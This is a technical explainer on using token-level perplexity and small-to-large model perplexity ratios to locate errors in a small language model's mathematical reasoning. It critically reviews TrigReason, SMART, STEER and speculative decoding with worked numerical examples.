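# Using token-level perplexity ratios to detect errors in a small language model's reasoning

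## What do perplexity and perplexity ratios measure?

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicted a piece of text. It is low when the model gave high probability to the words that came next, and high when it gave them little. Researchers have long used it to compare language models, and more recently to detect errors. A language model small enough to run on local hardware can work through a mathematics problem step by step, but if it makes a mistake partway through, every later step rests on that mistake. Having a stronger model grade each step is slow and expensive. The small model already computes a probability for each word as it writes, and several research groups have tried to use these probabilities to locate the mistake.

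The term "perplexity ratio" refers to two different quantities in this work. One is a large model's perplexity on a step divided by the small model's perplexity on the same step. The other, used in *TrigReason* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), is the fraction of a step's tokens that the small model was almost certain of, which can be calculated without a second model. The first can give no indication of an error on a step where the second is at its maximum.

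### From probabilities to perplexity

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, digits or symbols. The prefix is the question together with all the text before the token being scored. Given a prefix, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

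$$P(v \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and starts again. LMSYS (2026), a group that builds software for running and training models, notes that when a large model scores a small model's output, it scores the token the small model drew, which may not be the one the small model considered most probable.

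Before the draw, the software divides every logit by a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution. At a temperature of 0.1, the toy model's probability for "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.95, although the model itself hasn't changed. A measure of certainty is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature, and comparing two models requires using the same temperature for both.

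Token perplexity is one divided by the probability that the model gave to the token. For "all" it is 1/0.44, or about 2.3, at the ordinary temperature of 1. A value of 1 means certainty, and a value of 4 is what a blind choice among four equally likely tokens would give. For a sequence of $N$ tokens, perplexity is the geometric mean of the token perplexities. Cui, He and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, who trace the measure to a paper of 1977, write it in the usual logarithmic form:

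$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The division by $N$ is there because the probability of a text is a product of numbers below 1 and shrinks as the text grows. Without it, a long solution would look worse than a short one merely for being long.

Entropy is a related measure that describes the whole distribution, regardless of which token the model samples. It is high when probability is spread across many tokens. When entropy is low, the model can still produce a high-perplexity token if it happens to sample an unlikely one. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) averages entropy over segments of reasoning.

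### Steps and first errors

Researchers disagree on where a reasoning step begins and ends. Cui and colleagues treat each sentence as a step, for simplicity. *Oops, Wait* (2026), a study of discourse words in reasoning, splits steps at blank lines. The choice affects any average over a step, since one bad token changes the average more in a short sentence than in a long paragraph.

The first error in a solution is the earliest wrong step. If a model computes 7 × 8 as 54 and then adds 10 to get 64, the multiplication is the first error, and the addition is correct on its own. Token probabilities partly reflect this distinction because each one is conditional on the preceding text, including any mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation*, an account by the AI company Thinking Machines of training small models with a large one, describes a small model that treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying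 pan as pure arithmetic, overlooking that the ice would melt. The large model gave low probability to the tokens that began the misleading phrases. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it was predictable from the text before it. A search for improbable tokens may therefore find where the reasoning first goes wrong but miss the wrong answer that a user would read.

### Why one model's perplexity is a poor test of truth

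Next-token training rewards predictable, coherent text, but Jurafsky and Martin note that it has no way to enforce truth. High perplexity at a token may indicate a mistake, but it can also have other causes.

Rare wording can raise perplexity even when there is no error. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) treats a sentence's probability as depending on both its message and its wording. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" report the same event, yet a model can give them different probabilities. Perplexity can also rise where there are several good continuations. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) observed in *Surface Form Competition* that when "computer" and "PC" are both correct answers, they split the available probability, so each gets less than a single correct wording would. Such choices are common in reasoning text.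 A new sentence might start with "So", "Then", "Now" or "Next", and whichever word the model samples will have a lower probability even though it isn't an error.

Low perplexity doesn't guarantee correctness either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) notes that perplexity combines confidence with correctness, and proves that a model can have low perplexity on a string it fails to copy. Suppose a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, copies a string of zeros correctly and with certainty at every length. Then, for long enough strings, there must be another string that it fails to copy, such as the same zeros with a single 1 at the end. As the strings grow, the model's predictions for the two inputs converge, and the one wrong position has less effect on the average. The logarithm of the perplexity on the failed string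 therefore tends to zero, its value for perfect prediction. The paper reports the same tendency in a small transformer trained only on copying and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

That proof concerns whole outputs and assumes greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. In a reasoning step of twenty tokens, perplexity is averaged over much less text, so a single wrong token can raise it more. But a confident error, meaning a wrong token or step to which the small model gave high probability, has low perplexity under that model however short the text is.

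### Dividing by a second model's perplexity

Rare words and open choices should be hard for any model to predict. If a large model reads the same text and its perplexity rises in the same places, the common part can be divided out. Write $p_S$ for the small model's probability and $p_L$ for the large model's, each given the same prefix. The log-ratio of a token is

$$\ell_t = \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_L(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

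with natural logarithms. It is positive where the large model gives the token less probability than the small model did. Thinking Machines compute this same subtraction and use it as a penalty in training. The perplexity ratio of a step $s$ with $n$ tokens is then

$$\mathrm{PR}(s) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_L(s)}{\mathrm{PPL}_S(s)} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \in s} \ell_t\right)$$

Suppose the small model assigns a probability of 0.20 to the opening word "Next" and the large model assigns it 0.18. The token perplexities are 5 and about 5.6, both well above 1, but the ratio of the large model's perplexity to the small model's is only about 1.1. If the token is instead a wrong digit, to which the small model also assigns 0.20 but the large model assigns 0.01, the ratio is 20. The small model's perplexity is 5 in both cases, so it can't be used on its own to tell the two tokens apart.

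A similar idea has been used to detect machine-written text. *DACTYL* (2025) recounts the "capybara problem": two detectors failed to recognise a GPT-4 response about a capybara astrophysicist as machine-written. Perplexity alone is misleading here because an odd prompt brings together words that rarely appear side by side. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) corrects for this by dividing one model's log-perplexity by a measure of how surprising one model's predictions are to another. Unlike the formula above, this one divides logarithms and uses the models' whole distributions. Its success with machine-written text supports the reasoning behind a two-model ratio, but is weak evidence of how well such a ratio finds mistakes.

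The cancellation is also incomplete. The log-ratio, averaged over text sampled from the small model, equals the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models' distributions agree and positive otherwise. Correct steps will therefore tend to score somewhat above 1, so 1 is not a natural cut-off between correct and incorrect steps.

Perplexities are harder to compare when models use different tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 models from five families and found that differences in tokenization can shift perplexity by up to 21.6%. If two models split a reasoning step differently, their tokens must be realigned before a token-by-token log-ratio can be computed. Models from the same family usually share a tokenizer, which avoids the problem.

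*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses cross-model perplexity, which is the second model's perplexity on the first model's text, without dividing by the first model's own perplexity. This measure would give the harmless "Next" a score of 5.6. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge a similar weakness, which is that the measure can penalise the phrasing of a correct answer. Where the small model was nearly certain, its own perplexity is close to 1, so dividing by it barely changes the score.

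### The one-model quantity, and a worked example

TrigReason's quantity, here called the low-perplexity share, counts the tokens in a step whose perplexity under the small model is below a threshold $\tau$:

$$r_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \in s} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{PPL}_S(t) < \tau\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula uses only one model. Zhao and colleagues call the result `ppl_ratio` in the TrigReason algorithm and a perplexity ratio in their tables of examples, which is how the confusion arises. With $\tau$ at 1.05, a token counts if the small model gave it a probability above about 0.952. One passage of the paper gives the threshold as 0.85 instead of the 1.05 used elsewhere, but no token could meet that threshold because perplexity never falls below 1. Zhao and colleagues treat a high share of tokens that meet the condition as a warning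 of overconfidence.

An invented step shows how the measures differ. The small model writes "x = 12." as four tokens, and the correct value is 15.

| Token | Small model's probability | Large model's probability | Small model's token perplexity | Large model's token perplexity | Ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| = | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
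| 12 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 1.04 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 2.95 |
| . | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

The small model's perplexity on the step is 1.03, which doesn't suggest an error. The large model's is 2.18, so the perplexity ratio is about 2.1. The third token has a ratio of 19.2, but averaging over the four tokens greatly reduces it. The low-perplexity share is 1.0 because all four of the small model's token perplexities are below 1.05.

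If 12 is instead the right value and the large model assigns it a probability of 0.95, the perplexity ratio drops to about 1.01. The low-perplexity share is still 1.0, since none of the values in its formula have changed. Both results would be the same if 12 were wrong and the large model still assigned it 0.95. Neither quantity can therefore distinguish a correct step from a shared error, which is a mistake to which the large model also assigns a high probability.

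### Confident wording is something else

A word's probability measures how predictable it was at that point in the text, regardless of how confident it sounds. "Clearly" may have a high probability even when the claim that follows contains a number with a probability of 0.3. A hesitant word such as "wait" may have a probability of 0.99 if the model often writes it after a calculation, while "therefore" can have a low probability merely because "so" and "thus" would have done as well.

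Studies of phrases that express how certain a model is give little reason to use them in place of probabilities. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) measured the assertiveness of the wording and the model's internal confidence separately, and found that the same phrase went with substantially different internal confidence on different datasets. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025), which examined only English phrases, found that even the ranking of phrases by confidence was inconsistent across datasets. TrigReason also treats wording and probabilities separately. It finds hesitation words with a fixed list and computes the share of low-perplexity tokens from probabilities.

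### Cost, false alarms and misses

A scoring pass is one run of a model over existing text to get the probability of each token. It is faster than generation because the model can process all the tokens in parallel. To generate a solution of 500 tokens, a model ordinarily has to run about 500 times in succession, since each run needs the token before it. The documentation of verl, a library for training language models, describes a scoring pass in which the large model reads the question and the response, then generates a single dummy token.

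Gorbett and Jana estimate that having the second model write its own answer takes between one and N times the compute of a scoring pass, where N is the number of tokens in the answer. They describe the compute for scoring as negligible for multiple-choice questions and more substantial for written arithmetic of up to 256 tokens, though well below what the stronger model needs for generation. The low-perplexity share requires no scoring pass, because the small model's probabilities are available as it writes.

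Using any of these scores to detect errors requires choosing a threshold. A false alarm is a sound step that the detector flags, and a miss is a wrong step that it doesn't flag. Suppose two wrong steps have perplexity ratios of 2.1 and 1.1, and three sound steps have ratios of 1.0, 1.05 and 1.2. Flagging every step above 1.15 catches the first wrong step, misses the second and raises one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 1.08 catches both wrong steps and still raises one false alarm.

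AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates wrong items from right ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong item scores as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The five steps above form six pairs of one wrong and one right step, and the wrong step scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. The items can be steps or whole answers, and an AUROC for one does not apply to the other. Gorbett and Jana's figures are for whole answers.

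AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare errors are. If 20 steps in 1,000 are wrong, a detector that catches 16 of them and flags a tenth of the correct steps will raise 98 false alarms, about six for every error it finds.

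## Does a small model's own overconfidence mark its bad steps?

When the low-perplexity share of a step is close to 1, the small model was nearly certain of almost every token it wrote. TrigReason treats this as a warning that the step may be wrong. If the share passes a cut-off, the system discards the step and has a large model write a new one. Zhao and colleagues posted the method in April 2026 and published it that July.

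The evidence for the rule consists of an analysis of small models' mistakes and accuracy results for the whole system. The system also has two other ways of calling on the large model, so good overall results don't by themselves show that overconfidence marks errors.

### TrigReason's three triggers

TrigReason pairs a small reasoning model, either DeepSeek-R1-1.5B or Qwen3-0.6B, with a large one of 30 to 32 billion parameters. An earlier system, SpecReason, has the large model grade every step. Zhao and colleagues wanted to call the large model less often. They compared correct and incorrect solutions to AIME24, the 30 problems from a 2024 American high-school mathematics contest, and concluded that small models typically fail in three ways, each of which has a separate trigger in TrigReason.

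Small models often choose a poor approach at the start. On one triangle problem, a small model put points A and B at (0, 0) and (5, 0). This is valid, but it makes the later algebra much harder than placing side BC along the axis, as the large models often did. In TrigReason, the large model therefore writes the first 20 steps of every solution, which Zhao and colleagues call strategic priming.

Small models also write "wait", "alternatively" and "perhaps" without making progress. When three steps in a row contain such expressions from a fixed list, the large model writes the next step.

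The overconfidence trigger targets slips in demanding calculations, which can come after hundreds of correct steps. If $r_s$ is the low-perplexity share of step $s$ and $\rho$ is the cut-off, the large model rewrites the step when

$$r_s > \rho$$

Zhao and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.75 with Qwen3-0.6B as the small model and 0.85 with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. The large model works from the same prefix and doesn't see the rejected draft. The system can compute the share only after the small model finishes a step, so both models write every step that goes to the large model.

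They explain the rule by saying that a small model stops exploring when a step is beyond its capacity and instead reproduces memorised patterns from its training data. The resulting text is fluent and highly predictable to the model, but shallow. They call this state cognitive overload.

Two details matter for reproducing the trigger. The token threshold is misprinted as 0.85 instead of 1.05 in the experimental settings of both the preprint and the published version, and at 0.85 the trigger would never fire. Zhao and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, but they don't state whether they computed perplexity before or after applying it, which can change whether a token passes the test. For example, a token with a probability of 0.90 and a single rival at 0.10 fails at a temperature of 1, because the test requires about 0.952. At 0.6, its probability rises to about 0.975 and it passes.

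### What the 94.6% counts

The main evidence comes from 160 traces, or complete reasoning texts, that small models wrote on 10 problems where they did much worse than large models. Zhao and colleagues found clear errors in 93 of them. Of these 93 traces, 88 (94.6%) contained a step with a low-perplexity share above 0.85. Only 38.1% of all steps had a share that high.

The two percentages can't be compared directly, because one counts traces and the other counts steps. A trace with many steps has many chances to include a confident one. If every step independently had a 38.1% chance of exceeding the cut-off, the chance of finding at least one such step among six would be

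$$1 - 0.619^6 \approx 0.94$$

Traces of six steps would therefore produce the same figure even if confidence had nothing to do with errors.

The real traces were probably much longer than six steps. When TrigReason ran on AIME24 with a cut-off of 0.85, the 20 opening steps made up 8.3% of the total, which implies an average of about 240 steps per solution. At that length, nearly every trace should contain a step above the cut-off, whether or not it contains an error, so it is odd that five of the 93 traces had none. Confident steps may cluster in certain traces. Or Zhao and colleagues may have checked only the wrong steps, and found that in 88 traces the wrong step itself was above the cut-off. Their wording allows this reading, which would make the evidence considerably stronger. They don't report how many of the 67 traces without clear errors contained a step above the cut-off, which would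 have helped to decide between these explanations.

Even on the favourable reading, most flagged steps would be sound. Suppose that 5% of steps are wrong and that the rule catches 94.6% of them. Out of 1,000 steps, 50 are wrong and the rule flags 47 of those. But it flags 381 steps in total, so the other 334 are sound:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.946}{0.381} \approx 0.12$$

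If a trace of 240 steps contained only one wrong step, about 1% of the flagged steps would be wrong.

A rule this imprecise would be of little use for showing a user where a solution went wrong, but it could still help a system decide which steps to rewrite. In the example with 1,000 steps, only about three of the 619 steps that the rule does not flag are wrong. Having a large model rewrite a correct step wastes computation but usually does little harm to the solution.

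Another weakness of the comparison with all steps is that the wrong steps may have high shares simply because they are calculations. Clear errors are easiest to identify in calculations, which consist largely of copied numbers, operators and brackets that are easy to predict. A typical trace also includes planning, second thoughts and changes of direction, where many different words could come next. A fairer test would compare wrong calculations with correct ones of similar length, but Zhao and colleagues don't report one.

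### Errors from the traces

Zhao and colleagues print twelve steps that they label incorrect, with low-perplexity shares from 0.863 to 0.974. One comes near the end of a solution to the triangle problem, which asks for the length AP as a fraction. The small model had correctly reached

$$AP = \sqrt{\frac{1100^2 + (1000\sqrt{14})^2}{507^2}}$$

The square of $1000\sqrt{14}$ is 14,000,000, but the small model wrote 1,400,000. With the right value, the sum under the root is 15,210,000, whose square root is exactly 3,900, and AP is 3900/507 = 100/13, or about 7.69. With the wrong value, the sum is 2,610,000, and AP is about 3.19. The wrong result can't be written as a fraction of whole numbers, so the mistake could have been detected from the question itself.

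The share for this step was 0.955, so about one token in 22 fell outside the near-certain group. The paper doesn't give probabilities for individual tokens, so we can't tell whether the wrong digits were among them. After the mistake, the small model added 1,210,000 and 1,400,000 correctly and copied the total into the next expression. Those later tokens are easy to predict from the preceding text, so they raise the share. A step can therefore score as overconfident even if the tokens containing the error fall outside the near-certain group. At a cut-off of 0.85, a step of 100 tokens can contain up to 14 tokens of any perplexity and still trigger a rewrite.

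Other examples are equally ordinary slips. In a step with a share of 0.931, the small model tried to simplify 50,625/(22 × 325). It divided the numerator by 25 but not the denominator, and it miscalculated 22 × 325 as 7,325 instead of 7,150. Zhao and colleagues discuss only the uneven division. In a step with a share of 0.960, the small model converted 2 hours and 24 minutes to 168 minutes by adding 24 to 144, although 144 already included the 24. The small model lost a minus sign in the step with the highest share, 0.974.

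Of the examples, a volume formula with a share of 0.952 best fits the memorisation account. It resembles the standard formula for a tetrahedron whose opposite edges are equal, but without the squares on the edge lengths. That looks like a half-remembered pattern, unless the letters already stood for squared lengths. The arithmetic slips are harder to explain by memorisation. Zhao and colleagues don't test the explanation, for example by checking whether the wrong sequences are common in training data.

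Two of the twelve steps appear correct as printed. One places the vertices of a rhombus centred at the origin at plus and minus half of each diagonal. The other divides a 9-kilometre walk by a speed of 3 km/h to get 3 hours, or 180 minutes. Their shares were 0.863 and 0.935. Either the labels are unreliable or the mistakes are in surrounding text that the paper leaves out.

### Accuracy at different cut-offs

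If overconfidence marks the steps that matter, raising the cut-off should reduce accuracy, because the large model then rewrites fewer of those steps. Zhao and colleagues tested this on AIME24 and also varied the other two triggers. The accuracies are for whole answers, averaged over 16 attempts per problem, and the other percentages are shares of all reasoning steps.

| Cut-off | Priming steps | Hesitation trigger | Overconfidence handovers | All large-model steps | Accuracy |
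|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 20 | on | 38.5% | 50.9% | 30.0% |
| 0.85 | 20 | on | 26.0% | 39.0% | 29.6% |
| 0.95 | 20 | on | 11.5% | 25.1% | 26.25% |
| 0.85 | 10 | on | 26.4% | 35.5% | 27.5% |
| 0.85 | 20 | off | 26.0% | 34.3% | 23.3% |

DeepSeek-R1-1.5B alone scored 13.8%, and QwQ-32B alone scored 29.2%. Accuracy falls as the cut-off rises, although the paper has this reversed in one sentence. Lowering the cut-off from 0.85 to 0.75 sends another 12.5% of steps to the large model but raises accuracy by only 0.4 points, or two more correct answers out of 480. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 lowers accuracy by 3.3 points, or 16 answers. The standard error of the difference between two sets of 480 attempts could be up to 2.9 points, so even the larger change is not firm evidence. Zhao and colleagues report that accuracy dropped significantly when they turned the trigger off by setting the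 cut-off to 1.

None of these comparisons separates the effect of which steps are handed over from the effect of how many. A lower cut-off hands more steps to a much stronger model, which could raise accuracy however the steps were chosen. The missing control is a version that keeps the other two triggers and hands over 26% of the steps at random. If it also scored about 29.6%, choosing steps by their low-perplexity share would be no better than choosing them at random. Handing over the 26% of steps with the lowest shares would be an even more direct test.

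The last row of the table offers a partial substitute. With the hesitation trigger off, the large model wrote 34.3% of the steps and accuracy was 23.3%. With that trigger on and a cut-off of 0.95, the large model wrote 25.1% of the steps and accuracy was 26.25%. The difference in accuracy is about one standard error, but it suggests that the choice of steps matters as well as the number. Hesitation also seems to be a better marker of bad steps than overconfidence. The hesitation trigger fired on fewer than 5% of steps, but turning it off lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, almost twice the drop from removing more than half of the overconfidence handovers.

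Removing priming also reduced accuracy. Zhao and colleagues call the fall of 25.4% "absolute", but it must be relative, since an absolute fall of that size would leave accuracy at about 4%, well below what the small model achieves on its own.

The complete system also does well on other benchmarks, so its settings work beyond the contest that inspired them. Averaged over four pairs of models, its accuracy was 105.8% of the large model's on AIME24, 104.7% on the following year's contest and 99.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the same cut-off but only five priming steps, it scored 68.7% on the logic problems of BIG-Bench Hard, against 67.5% for the large model and 42.2% for the small one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it scored 94.8%, against 95.7% for the large model and 59.3% for the small one.

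The results that exceed the large model's need some caution because Zhao and colleagues limited most solutions to 8,192 tokens, and the large model alone pulled ahead when they raised the limit. Like the ablations, these benchmark scores can't isolate the effect of the overconfidence rule, because the large model always writes the opening steps and can also step in after hesitation. Zhao and colleagues write that the link between overconfidence and actual errors "remains insufficiently understood".

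### Systems that treat low confidence as the warning

Two systems from 2025 also divide the steps of a solution between a small and a large model, but they use the large model when the small one has low confidence.

*Guiding Reasoning in Small Language Models with LLM Assistance* (Kim, Yi et al., 2025) presents SMART, which averages the probabilities of a small model's tokens after each reasoning step. If the average is below about 0.93, a large model replaces the step. In a second version, the score comes from a process reward model, which is trained to grade individual reasoning steps. Kim and colleagues tested both versions on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with Qwen and Llama small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Both versions improved accuracy similarly, although the process reward model did better when the system generated many solutions per problem. The headline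 saving of up to 90% of the large model's tokens comes from experiments with the process reward model, so it isn't evidence for token probabilities.

*Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes STEER, which measures confidence differently. At each token position, STEER takes the small model's highest logit over the vocabulary, even if the model sampled a different token. It averages these values over the step, using only the tokens in mathematical expressions when the task is mathematics. The resulting score isn't a form of perplexity, because adding the same positive number to every logit would raise the score but leave all the probabilities, and therefore the perplexity, unchanged.

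STEER decides what counts as a low score by collecting the current step's scores across many questions and fitting two overlapping bell curves to them, one for confident steps and one for unconfident steps. If a score probably belongs to the lower curve, the large model writes the next step. The unconfident step stays in the solution, except at the beginning, where the large model rewrites it.

With Gemma 3 models of 4 and 12 billion parameters, STEER scored 85.8% on MATH500, compared with 73.4% for the small model and 84.4% for the large one, and used 23% less computation than the large model alone. With Qwen2.5-Math models, Lee and colleagues also report a 20% relative gain over the large model on AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 48% less computation. STEER scored 10.0% and the large model 8.33%, a difference of two correct answers on 120 problems. On planning, multi-step question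 answering and logic puzzles, STEER scored lower than the large model. With the Gemma models, it averaged 58.0% and the large model averaged 63.4%.

Lee and colleagues went further than Zhao and colleagues by comparing the highest logit with entropy and the highest probability. They sent the same fraction of steps to the large model for each measure to keep computation similar. The highest logit gave the best accuracy overall, though the three measures were about equal when only the least confident steps were sent. The choice of measure can therefore matter even when computation is similar. They tested only rules that act on low confidence, so their results can't show whether a rule that acts on high confidence would do worse.

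Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong step passes SMART's test and can mislead the steps after it. TrigReason tries to address this weakness. Low confidence also produces false alarms. In one of SMART's published examples, the small model begins to simplify (1 + 2i)6 − 3i by correctly proposing to multiply each term in the brackets by 6, but the large model replaces this step with an equivalent one.

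### Can both be right?

The two kinds of rule summarise a step in different ways, so they are not exact opposites. TrigReason counts how many tokens are nearly certain and ignores how uncertain the others are. SMART's average falls sharply if even a few tokens are very improbable. Three invented 20-token steps show the difference, with SMART's threshold at 0.93 and TrigReason's cut-off at 0.85.

| Token probabilities | Average probability | Low-perplexity share | SMART | TrigReason |
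|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 at 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | keeps | rewrites |
| 12 at 0.99, 8 at 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.60 | rewrites | keeps |
| 18 at 0.99, 2 at 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | rewrites | rewrites |

Both rules flag the third step. It resembles a routine calculation in which the small model samples an unlikely digit and then continues with likely tokens. If many errors have this form, both systems could catch them, and TrigReason's success would not depend on errors being confident. Token probabilities for the wrong steps in its 93 traces would show how often this happens.

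Timing could also reconcile the findings. A small model might make a mistake confidently and become less certain as its consequences accumulate. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide some relevant evidence in *InfoDensity*. They had five models, including TrigReason's DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, score solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked the first wrong step. For each step, the researchers calculated how far the average entropy had dropped since the previous one. This drop distinguished first errors from correct steps about as well as guessing, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.53.

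Over whole solutions, though, entropy ended lower in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. With two Qwen3 models on the harder problems, entropy in the incorrect solutions stayed flat or rose slightly as the reasoning continued. Wei and colleagues excluded everything after the first error from the step-level test but kept most of it in the whole-solution analysis, so some of the difference may arise after that error. The step-level test measured changes in entropy while the models read text, so it doesn't directly test the low-perplexity share of a small model's own steps.

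Other evidence from whole traces also counts against overconfidence as a general sign of error. *ERR+* (2026) tracked token entropy through the solutions of several large reasoning models and found that it fell more sharply in correct traces than in incorrect ones. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that the calibration error of confidence based on token probabilities grew from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. This error is the gap between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers, judged by the final answer rather than by each step. The increase suggests that a fixed confidence threshold may mean different things early and late in a solution. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cautions against interpreting the level of entropy on its own, because low entropy can reflect either a sound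 conclusion or an early commitment to a wrong path.

The type of model may also matter. TrigReason uses small models that write long chains of reasoning before answering, whereas Kim and colleagues and Lee and colleagues tested ordinary instruction-following models and models tuned for mathematics. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared answers from Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Althoubi trained a linear predictor to judge whether whole answers were correct from six signals, including the log-probability of the answer's tokens. With reasoning off, the coefficient for log-probability was +0.129, so higher confidence counted in favour of the answer. With reasoning on, it was −0.176, so higher confidence counted against the answer.

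Althoubi suggests that a reasoning chain settles on an answer before the model writes it down. The probability of the answer's tokens would then reflect how firmly the chain committed to the answer, not how likely the answer is to be right. This is close to Zhao and colleagues' idea of overconfidence, and all four reasoning models in the study had negative weights. The evidence is still indirect. A weight in a predictor with six signals depends on the other five, so a negative one doesn't prove that confident answers are wrong more often overall. The sign also didn't flip between modes in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, where it was negative in both. *ERR+* also found higher entropy in reasoning models' incorrect traces, so their errors are not generally confident throughout.

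Zhao and colleagues needed different cut-offs for their two small models. If the direction of the signal can also change between models, a developer would need labelled steps from each new model to find out whether high or low confidence better indicates a bad step.

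## How does a larger model show where the reasoning went wrong?

We can compare the small model's probabilities with a large model's. Positions where the log-ratio between the two is high are candidates for where the reasoning went wrong.

### The procedure

This comparison is the basis of on-policy distillation, which trains a small model on its own text using a large model's scores. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of the Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 models all use it. The scoring also works without any training. As the small model writes, the software stores the log-probability of each token. The large model then processes the question and the solution in one pass, which gives its own log-probability for each of those tokens. Some papers, including *Muted Distillation* (2026), calculate the log-ratio by subtracting the small model's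 value from the large model's, so a suspect token has a negative score.

Each score depends only on the token and the text before it, so scoring doesn't require a complete solution. Thinking Machines note that this allows training on partial solutions. An application could also check a solution while the small model is still writing it.

Suppose the problem is to find the original price of a shirt that costs 40 dollars after a 20% discount. The answer is 50, because 40 is 80% of the original price. The small model writes "Add 20% of 40, which is 8, so the shirt cost 48." Invented probabilities for three of the tokens show what the scores might look like.

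| Token | Small model's probability | Large model's probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 0.60 | 0.03 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 48 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

"Add" begins the wrong method and has by far the highest log-ratio. The 8 is correct arithmetic. The 48 is wrong, but it follows from the preceding words, and the large model computes the probability of the 48 from those words.

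### The link to speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses the same comparison to make a large model faster. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, had a small model draft several tokens at a time and a large model score the whole draft in parallel. Their algorithm accepts each drafted token with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p_L(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right) = \min\left(1, e^{-\ell_t}\right)$$

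where $\ell_t$ is the log-ratio. The algorithm always keeps a token that the large model finds at least as likely as the small model did. With a log-ratio of 3.00, "Add" has a 5% chance of surviving, while "48" has a 97% chance.

After the first rejection, the algorithm discards the rest of the draft, because those tokens followed the rejected one. It draws a replacement for the rejected token from those to which the large model gives more probability than the small one, in proportion to the difference. Leviathan and colleagues prove that the resulting text has exactly the same distribution as text from the large model alone. In their tests, the method made an 11-billion-parameter model two to three times faster.

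They also show that the chance of accepting the next drafted token, before the small model has drawn it, equals the overlap between the two distributions:

$$\sum_v \min\left(p_S(v), p_L(v)\right)$$

Suppose the only likely alternative to "Add" is "Divide", which would begin the correct method. The small model gives "Divide" a probability of 0.40, and the large model gives it 0.97. The overlap is 0.03 + 0.40 = 0.43.

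A rejected token may still be correct. If the small model starts a sentence with "So" 60% of the time and "Then" 40% of the time, and the large model does the reverse, the overlap is 0.8. The algorithm therefore rejects one draft token in five, although either word would do, because it is designed to reproduce the large model's distribution. Acceptance also involves a random draw, so the same token can pass in one run and fail in the next. An error detector can avoid this randomness by comparing the log-ratio with a fixed threshold, and it can continue checking tokens after the first suspect one.

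### The average log-ratio is a KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For the two models' predictions at a single position, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_L) = \sum_v p_S(v) \log \frac{p_S(v)}{p_L(v)}$$

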